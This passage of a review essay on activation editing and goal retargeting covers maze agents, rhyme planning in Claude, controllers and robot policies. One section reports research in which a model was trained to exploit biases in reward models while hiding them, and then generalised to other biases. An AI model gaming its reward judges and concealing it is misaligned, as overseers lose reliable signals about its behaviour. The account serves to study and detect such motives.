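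When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In the example they examined token by token, the edit worked only when made at the newline token.

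The model also changed the words leading up to the last one, so that the line still made sense. Nobody has yet reported a similar experiment for Sokoban, in which an edit moves a target and the network finds its own way there. But the line was supposed to rhyme, and after the edit it ended in "green" when the first line ended in "light". The injected word replaced the target without passing whatever test the model normally applies to candidates.

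The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and training the transcoder takes a lot of computation. *What's the plan?* introduces much simpler techniques and reports that steering can change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models.

### The same information, unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether other models also keep their rhyme at the newline. They studied three families of open-weight models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in more than ten sizes. They first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes predicted the word clearly better than probes trained on the first token of the new line, although that token is closer to the rhyme.

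Then they copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, one layer and one token at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, copying a single layer at the newline switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying at the newline had almost no effect in any layer. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and copying activations at that word switched the rhyme effectively.

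The rhyme can be read at the newline in all three models, but only one model depends on it. Ma and Rui point out that a token can pick up information by attending to the word that contains it, even if nothing later uses that information. The exact size of the 63 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates between 40 and 90 percent, but the difference from the other two models is much larger than that uncertainty.

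They also found that the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B mainly through five attention heads. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, so testing the heads one by one would have suggested that none of them mattered. Replacing the top three together also had no measurable effect, but replacing all five produced the other rhyme in 46 percent of samples.

### The part of a concept that the model uses

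An edit can fail even at the right token if it changes the wrong part of the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method for finding the right part in Claude models, called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the method computes the direction in a layer's activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later.

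To swap one concept for another, they read how strongly the activations point along the two words' directions and exchange the two numbers. If V contains the two directions, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (which reads off the two strengths), and σ swaps them, the edit is

h′ = h + V(σ(V⁺h) − V⁺h)

For example, if "spider" has strength 3 and "ant" has strength 0, they become 0 and 3, and the rest of h stays the same. In a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, this edit changed the answer from 8 to 6, although the text included neither animal's name. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It could also replace a planned rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so that a line ending in "coming fight" ended in "morning light"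 instead.

The researchers then built concept vectors in a more usual way, by averaging the model's activations when it is about to talk about a concept. They split each vector into a small part made of lens directions, which accounts for 6 or 7 percent of its variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they tried to change its answer. Swapping the small part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

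Nothing in a probe's training favors the small part. If the remainder also identifies the concept, a probe can be accurate by relying on it, but the direction it learns will then be a poor steering vector. Something like this could explain why researchers can read goals more easily than they can change them, though nobody has run the same comparison on a goal in an agent.

Whether the small part matters also depends on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable from the activations in both cases. An edit that changes what a model reports about its target might therefore leave its routine behavior unchanged,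 so a test of retargeting has to measure what the agent does.

The researchers also applied these edits at many tokens and across a range of layers, which fits the finding by Arghal and colleagues that copying a single layer was never enough. A swap in lens directions across several layers would be a good next experiment on the written grids.

### Controllers for subgoals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, came closer to giving an agent a new destination. They trained sequence models from scratch to predict each next action in recordings of agents that visited colored places in a certain order. The recordings came from a grid world and from a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They had no labels for where the agents were heading, but a linear probe could read the current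 subgoal from the grid-world model's activations, with growing confidence as the agent's movements revealed it.

The researchers then froze the model and trained a separate controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e in one layer to

e + Ue

This change depends on the current activations, whereas a steering vector adds the same numbers every time. For example, if U adds half of e's first number to its second, then (2, 1) becomes (2, 2), but (0, 1) stays the same.

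When a controller is switched on, the model heads for the corresponding color. By switching controllers in the right order, the researchers got the frozen model to complete new combinations in sequences longer than those in its training data, with a high success rate. The walls and colored places were also in new arrangements, so a controller, like the offsets in Heist, specifies a kind of target, and the model still has to find it.

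Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, while the probe read the subgoal best at a different layer and could still read it at the last one. This makes sense if the later layers gradually turn the subgoal into an action. The subgoal may still be readable at the last layer even though the network has already used it to choose the action.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained each controller on examples of agents reaching its subgoal, so the controller may add some skill as well as select a target. But a single linear change to one layer is unlikely to contain a route around unfamiliar walls. The result also fits the earlier suggestion that a network's target is easiest to change in the ways it changed during training, since these models had learned to imitate agents with many different subgoals and had to infer which subgoal each agent was pursuing.

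In a second experiment, another network learned from recordings, without labels, to produce the controllers. It learned to keep one controller for many steps before switching to the next, and the switches coincided almost perfectly with the changes of subgoal. Reinforcement learning could then choose among controllers instead of single actions, which solved tasks where ordinary fine-tuning failed because random actions had only about a one-in-a-million chance of earning a reward. The method stopped working when the researchers trained the two networks together instead of freezing the first, so the subgoals apparently come from the original model's training.

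### Robots that follow instructions

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers have edited these models' activations in several ways, mostly to change how the robot moves. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow". Activating them changed the height or speed of the robot's arm, both in simulation and on a real robot. This may work better than rewording the instruction.

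Edits of a fixed strength can fail when the robot's situation keeps changing. In an example from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an edit meant to raise the arm's path raised it so far that the robot hit the top of a microwave. The paper proposes a controller that uses feedback to adjust the strength of the edit as the robot moves. The activation edits in the maze also had a fixed strength, but an overly strong edit there only makes the mouse walk into a wall.

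Simple steering vectors may also be less effective in these models. *DiMaS* (2026) examines why linear edits that work in language models fall short in the part of the network that produces movements. It replaces those edits with a learned map from one distribution of activations to another.

Two other methods are meant to make success more likely rather than to produce a particular motion. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compares activations from successful and failed attempts and uses the difference to rescale activations in later attempts. *RoboIRS* (2026) pushes a policy towards internal states that predict success when conditions differ from those in training. Neither method changes the task given in the instruction.

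*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates two questions that apply equally to goals. The probing question is whether the activations contain enough information to predict the effect of a possible action. The steering question is whether changing the activations can push that effect towards a desired value through the policy's own behavior. For robots, researchers have answered the steering question mostly for height, speed and success, and much less for which object the robot goes after.

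### From topics to motives

Alexander Turner and several colleagues from the maze project carried the idea of the cheese vector over to language models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call their method activation addition. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations h₊ and h₋ in one layer. When the model later reads a user's prompt with activations h, they replace these with

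h + c(h₊ − h₋)

at the first few tokens, where c sets the strength. The model then continues as usual.

In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a vector for weddings raised the share of texts that mentioned them from about 2 percent to over 90 percent when applied at the best layer. The vector hardly changed the model's answers on nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences in which it had to fill in a fact, which the researchers used to check for side effects. Other vectors had clearer side effects. In the OPT model, a sentiment vector raised the share of negative film reviews that the model continued positively from 44.5 to 56.4 percent, but a measure of clumsy writing more than doubled. The researchers did not test how steering affects reasoning.

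They speculate that activation addition "changes the model's currently active mixture of goals and priorities", but the experiments don't establish this. A model that keeps bringing up weddings may have acquired something like an aim, or wedding words may simply have become more likely at each step. This is weaker evidence of a goal than the mouse getting around walls to reach its false cheese, because the model has no obstacle to overcome when it writes about weddings.

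*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that nobody knows precisely why steering works, and builds on a theory in which a steering vector shifts the model's estimate of how likely a concept is to apply. On this view, a steering vector works much like evidence in the prompt. A wedding vector would make the model act as if it were in the middle of a text about weddings, which is more like giving it false information about its situation than giving it a new motive.

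Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply the same approach to character traits. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a similar recipe for other behaviors, such as a preference for owls. The researchers write five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that call for the behavior and five that call for something else, such as a preference for eagles. They ask the model 20 questions under each prompt, five times each, and extract a vector for the behavior from the resulting 500 responses on each side.

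They also test a vector for side effects by steering towards one behavior and checking whether another appears. They then repeat the test after removing the part of the vector that points towards the second behavior. If the side effect disappears, it came from overlap between the two directions. If it remains, the model itself links the two behaviors. Their summary figures use the highest rate across all 32 layers and every strength they tried, so they show steering at its best rather than how reliably a setting chosen in advance would work.

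### A motive that training put there

Anthropic researchers gave a model something closer to a standing goal than the topics and traits that a researcher adds for one conversation. They trained it to seek high scores from reward models, the automated judges that score a language model's answers during training. The model first read invented documents about biases in these judges, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. It then began to exploit other biases that it had only read about, which suggests a general aim rather than a set of separate habits.

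The researchers used a transcoder to find a feature for the biases described in the documents. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format from the same text. Training had apparently tied the motive to the model's role as an assistant.

They then suppressed this feature and several related ones. One of the biases that the model had only read about was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. In one example, the probability that the model would add such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent. In another, before suppression, the model listed law schools and then usually told the user to call the emergency number or to vote. Mentions of the emergency number fell from 42 to 6 percent, and mentions of voting fell from 56 percent to zero.

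When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but unlike in the other examples, it did so mainly through connections that did not involve the bias features. Training had rewarded chocolate directly, and the model seems to have learned it as a habit alongside the general motive. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a stronger habit might have survived. Anyone who wants to remove a goal from a trained model would have to find such habits too. The three examples cover only the biased responses, so they don't show whether suppressing the features harmed the model in other ways.

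The Jacobian lens can detect the same kind of motive. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the activations of a model trained to please reward models. To instill a better motive, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train its behavior in uninterrupted conversations, but that behavior also improved, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became readable from its activations. Suppressing the directions for those words largely reversed the improvement. In both cases the training material had stated the motive in words, which makes it easy to find with a method that searches word by word. A motive learned from rewards alone, like the mouse's, might not correspond to any word.

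## When does an edit amount to swapping a goal?

When Mini and colleagues first posted their results online, they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". CatGoddess, a reader on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, suggested that the channel might instead encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. Such a belief should change whenever someone moves the cheese, and channel 55 does change. If this is right, a large value in the channel would misinform the mouse about where the cheese is without affecting what it wants.

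### The case for calling it motivation

Peli Grietzer replied that the cheese-tracking channels are not interchangeable. Channels 42 and 88 both follow the cheese, but they seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. A large value has a broad effect in channel 88 but a local one in channel 42, whereas it should have much the same effect in both if the channels were copies of one belief.

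Another member of the team defined the mouse's cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to some region of the maze, provided that this region follows the cheese when there is cheese. By this definition, changing where the network represents the cheese as being is one way to change the motivation. In the same reply, they argued that every motive must consist of simpler operations that are not motives, so anyone who looks at the parts one by one can always ask where the motivation really is.

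Mini and colleagues also point out that Network 5 was trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, so a mouse that only went to that region would often have stopped short of the cheese and missed the reward. Yet the network didn't learn to pursue cheese everywhere. The researchers conclude that it learned several drives, each stronger in some situations than in others.

Their edits seem to act on these drives separately. Subtracting the cheese vector weakens the pull of the cheese and leaves the pull of the corner unchanged, while adding the top-right vector strengthens the pull of the corner. The two edits also work together. Turner says he would not have tried these interventions without shard theory, so the theory deserves some credit for suggesting experiments that worked.

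This is good evidence that several separable influences act on the mouse. It is weaker evidence that the edits change the influences themselves, because each influence could be responding to its own false information. Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese, and adding the top-right vector may have the same effect as falsely signaling an open corridor.

CatGoddess accepted that motives reduce to simpler parts and that false beliefs can redirect an agent, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter one. Suppose you want a robot to put red balls in a blue basket. For each new room, you would have to work out which false beliefs about the room would lead the robot to do that. The better the robot plans, the harder it is to predict how it will act on false beliefs. CatGoddess would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent, if there are any,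 that allow control at the level of "put the red balls in the blue basket".

The team agreed about the limits of belief edits. They added that retargeting a powerful AI's search didn't seem very practical, and that the main interest of the work was in how training forms motives. By the end, the two sides disagreed mostly about what to call channel 55, but the distinction would have practical consequences in a more capable agent.

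### Why the mouse's path cannot decide

Suppose the pull of a place on the mouse is

pull = p × v

where p is how strongly the network represents cheese there, and v is how much cheese counts. Real cheese in the left arm of a maze has p = 1 and v = 10, so its pull is 10. The right arm is empty, with p = 0 and no pull. An edit then gives the right arm a pull of 20, and the mouse turns right.

The edit may have raised p in the right arm to 2, which would be a false and unusually strong signal of cheese, or it may have given the right arm a pull unrelated to cheese. If the later layers use only the total pull, the mouse moves the same way in both cases.

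Telling them apart requires some behavior that depends on where the cheese is but not on wanting it, or the reverse. The maze game has no such behavior, because the mouse can only use the cheese's location to walk there or not, and there is no other object to want. Training episodes ended when the mouse reached the cheese, so the network also never learned to do anything with it.

### A maze with an apple in it

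Imagine a slightly richer game in which cheese earns 10 points and an apple earns 4 during training, and touching either one ends the episode. The mouse learns to reach both, but chooses the cheese when it can. A researcher then edits the mouse's network. In a maze with the cheese on the left and the apple on the right, the mouse now goes right.

The network may have acquired a preference for apples, but three kinds of false information would have the same result. It might represent the cheese as being on the right, mistake each object for the other, or fail to detect the cheese, leaving only the apple to pursue.

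Three more trials, all with exactly the same edit, separate these possibilities:

- In the exchange trial, the cheese and the apple trade places.
- In the box trial, the objects are back in their first positions, but each is in a closed box. Stepping on a blue tile opens cheese boxes and stepping on a red tile opens apple boxes, as the mouse learned in training.
- In the detour trial, the apple is on the right and the cheese lies in the short corridor leading to it. There is also a longer way round. A mouse that takes the short way touches the cheese, which ends the episode before it reaches the apple.

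| What the edit did | Exchange | Boxes | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cheese in the wrong place | goes right | blue tile | short way |
| Made the network confuse the objects | goes left | blue tile | long way |
| Hid the cheese | goes left | red tile | short way |
| Made the mouse prefer apples | goes left | red tile | long way |

Only a mouse that prefers apples goes left, steps on the red tile and takes the longer route. A mouse that mistakes the apple for cheese opens the wrong box, and one that can't detect the cheese runs into the cheese.

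The trials need controls. If the unedited mouse doesn't step on the red tile when the apple is the only object in the maze, a failure in the box trial isn't evidence about goals. Arghal and colleagues make the same point about behavioral tests in general, since an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

A mouse could also pass every trial because of another false belief, that apples are worth 20 points. But the network never receives its score as an input, so an internal estimate of apples' worth that guides every choice between apples and cheese is hard to distinguish from a preference for apples.

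These trials won't work on the maze network, because its game has no apples or boxes and its mazes have no loops. Heist is better suited to them. The offset that sends the agent to the green key may work by giving the network false information about its progress, but the researchers tested it in a maze without locks. In a level where the green key is behind a blue lock, an agent whose goal was the green key would fetch the blue key first. An agent acting on false information about its progress might walk up to the closed lock and get stuck.

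### Tests for the edits that exist

The apple maze suggests what to ask about any edit that someone describes as changing an agent's goal:

- Does the agent follow a new kind of object to wherever it is, without a new edit for each position?
- Does the same edit work in new layouts?
- Does the old goal stop pulling?
- Does the agent keep its skills?
- Does it find new means to the new goal, and stop when it gets there?
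- Does the change last when the editing stops?

Passing one of these tests usually rules out only one alternative. For example, if an agent follows a kind of object, that rules out a false belief about a place. The Heist agent passes this test but may still have false information about its progress.

The old goal can also keep some influence when the new one mostly controls what the agent does. Arghal and colleagues gave their language-model agent grids with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, although an agent indifferent to keys should take that path about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grids without the key, a difference too small to mean much over 100 pairs of runs. The agent got its goal from the instructions, but an attraction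 to keys from training still affected its route. An agent with an edited goal could likewise score well and still drift towards its old goal when doing so interfered little with the new one.

In the maze, whether the mouse stops at the target is hard to use as a test for a swapped goal. A mouse that had only been misinformed should look elsewhere when it reaches the target and finds no cheese. But the researchers reapply the edit at every step, and the network has no memory of having looked. The false signal would be as strong after the mouse arrived as before, so staying there wouldn't show that the mouse valued the place.

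How long an edit lasts is separate from what kind of change it makes. Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of their CoinRun network, so the change was permanent, but it only made the agent partly blind to buzzsaws. An edit that someone has to reapply at every step could still give an agent a real preference for as long as they keep applying it.

The table applies the tests to the main edits from earlier sections. "Cannot" means the network has no memory in which a change could last.

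| Edit | Follows a new kind of object | New layouts | Old goal stops pulling | Skills kept | New means; stops on arrival | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: large value in channel 55 | no, marks a place | for some targets | sometimes | mostly | new routes; stopping untested | cannot |
| Maze: cheese vector subtracted | no new target | if cheese is near the same place | mostly | yes | untested | cannot |
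| Heist: offset | yes | one maze shape | for the first choice | mostly | untested | cannot |
| Sokoban: route edits | no new target | yes | no | yes | new routes, same targets | no |
| Language model on a grid: all layers copied | no, copies a grid | small grids only | for one move | untested | untested | untested |
| Claude: planned word injected | a new word | 70% of 25 poems | yes, when it works | sense kept, rhyme lost in one example | new wording; line ends on the word | to the end of the line |
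| Sequence models: controllers | yes, a color | yes | while switched on | yes | new routes; stopping untested | untested |

Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers come closest to changing a goal. But the researchers decided when to switch controllers, so their test doesn't show whether the model would have stopped by itself. The model had also learned to pursue each of these colors in training, so a controller selects an existing subgoal rather than installing a new one.

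Of the edits in the table, only the one to the planned word had an effect that outlasted the edit itself. After an edit at the newline, the model was still working towards the new word several words later, because later tokens can access activations from earlier ones.

In Sokoban, the edits Taufeeque and colleagues made did not last. The agent usually returned to a better plan for the same targets, which is good evidence that the edits had changed its plan but not its goal.

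Anthropic's experiment on the model trained to please reward models isn't in the table because it removed a motive without adding another. It is still relevant because that motive was something like a standing goal. To replace it, an edit would have had to make the model pursue something else across many conversations and find its own ways of doing so.

### Activations the network never produces

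Another objection applies to beliefs and motives alike. The value of 5.5 in channel 55 is far above the channel's usual peak, so it may affect the mouse by a route that the network never normally uses. Suppose a later part of the network computes

max(0, a − 2)

from an activation a in channel 55. It outputs zero for every ordinary value of a, and 3.5 when a is 5.5. If this output moves the mouse, the edit works, but it reveals nothing about how the network normally pursues cheese.

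Moderate edits can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, the copying of activations from one run into another, in cases where researchers copy only the part that lies along a chosen direction. Their simplest example is a network that passes its input x to its output through three internal numbers:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

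output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number tracks x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Only the third both tracks x and affects the output.

Suppose x is 1, and a researcher copies information from a run in which x is 3, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference that lies along the chosen direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would be if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But h₃, which normally carries x to the output, is still 1. The output changed because the edit raised h₂, which is 0 in both original runs, to 1.

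Makelov and colleagues found effects of this kind in language models, along with a case where patching did identify the right part of the network. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would consider good. They also attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The arithmetic in the three-number example still holds, so the dispute is over how often such cases occur and which should count as errors.

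Real networks contain numbers like h₁. Ma and Rui found that the rhyme can be read from two large language models at the newline, but the models hardly use it there. An edit that combined such an unused signal with a dormant one could appear to reveal a plan.

For the maze, the best answer to this objection is the resampling experiment, in which Mini and colleagues used only patterns that the channels produce in ordinary runs. Combining channels from two mazes is unnatural wherever the cheese is, but the swaps changed the mouse's choice much less often when both mazes had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore seem to influence the mouse in normal operation.

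Resampling also gives some evidence that the mouse heads for the false location. It went there when the location was near the top-right corner, although it often goes that way anyway. The evidence for other locations comes mainly from the edits with artificial values. Retargeting doesn't seem to require a huge activation, because setting all eleven channels to +1.0 steered the mouse slightly better than the single extreme value did, and 1.0 is less than twice the usual peak in channel 55.

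Mini and colleagues point out that the edited mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores real cheese. One would expect this similarity if real and false cheese act through the same later layers. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a general pull towards the top right would weaken any signal from the bottom of the maze, whichever layers carried it.

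A direct check would be to put real cheese at the target, record the activations in the later layers, and compare them with those produced by the edit. If the edit works through the same processing the policy uses for real cheese, the two sets of activations should become more alike from layer to layer.

The objection has more force against the Heist offsets, which push whole layers outside their ordinary range.

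The purpose of an edit determines how much it matters whether the edit works through the policy's normal mechanism. If the aim is only to make the mouse go left, any mechanism that works is enough, although an unusual one may stop working in new situations. Finding out what the mouse was pursuing before the edit requires using the normal mechanism.

### Beliefs, desires and observers

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers provides useful terms for the dispute over channel 55. He wants researchers to explain AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. Each attitude has a content and a type, so the same content, "the cheese is on the right", can be believed, desired or feared. One central challenge he proposes is "thought logging", which means building tools that record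 a system's relevant attitudes over time.

Most of the methods in the earlier sections identify content. A probe can show that activations carry the position of the cheese, but not whether the network treats that position as a fact or a goal. Arghal and colleagues, who place their work in Chalmers's program, call the maps they decode the agent's beliefs about the grid. That is reasonable for walls, but the label is the researchers' interpretation, not a result of the probe. The type of attitude, such as belief or goal, depends on how the rest of the network uses the content, which the box and detour trials are designed to show.

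Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behavior nor internal states allow goal-directedness to be measured objectively. On their view, there is no objective answer to whether an edit swapped a goal. As Arghal and colleagues describe the argument, behavioral methods run into trouble when goals are coarse or underspecified, when agents are uncertain, and when several agents interact. The maze network is an example of underspecification, because "reach the cheese", "reach the yellow thing" and "end the episode" all described the same successful runs in training.

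If they are right, CatGoddess and the maze team could argue about the correct description of channel 55 without ever settling it. Observers do choose their descriptions, and two descriptions that predict the same behavior everywhere may be equally good. But whether an edited mouse steps on the red or the blue tile doesn't depend on the observer. If one observer says the mouse wants cheese and another says it wants apples, they will make different predictions, and one of them will be wrong.

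Arghal and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2016 showing that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the environments. The result requires strong assumptions, including that the agent sees everything, maximizes its utility perfectly, and behaves equally well in new environments. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. The maze network doesn't satisfy them, since its behavior changes when the cheese is outside the region where it appeared during training.

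Abel and Ho separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. In reinforcement learning, the form might be a set of reward numbers and the meaning an ordering of policies from better to worse. Two sets of numbers have the same meaning if they produce the same ordering, much as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend nearly the same behavior. On this account, changing the numbers that represent a goal swaps the goal only if it also changes the ordering.

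Some meanings don't fit some forms. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that, in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is a way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no ordinary reward function can express. Here an ordinary reward function is one that depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose a mouse passes two forks and we want it to turn the same way at both, either left-left or right-right. Each turn earns its own reward, so

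total(LL) + total(RR) = total(LR) + total(RL)

because both sides add up the same four rewards. The two acceptable routes therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The same limit applies to edits. If a network simply adds up the attractions of separate places or moves, changing those attractions can't give it the goal of turning the same way twice.

Goals should also combine with each other. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that in one situation wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging its two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, whereas combining the goals before planning a route would lead it to collect all three. Researchers could similarly give an edited agent two new targets at once and see whether it plans a route to both or just adds together its tendencies to move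 toward each. The maze network would be a poor subject because its training episodes ended at the first piece of cheese. A Sokoban agent already has to fill four targets in one level, so researchers could try adding two false ones.
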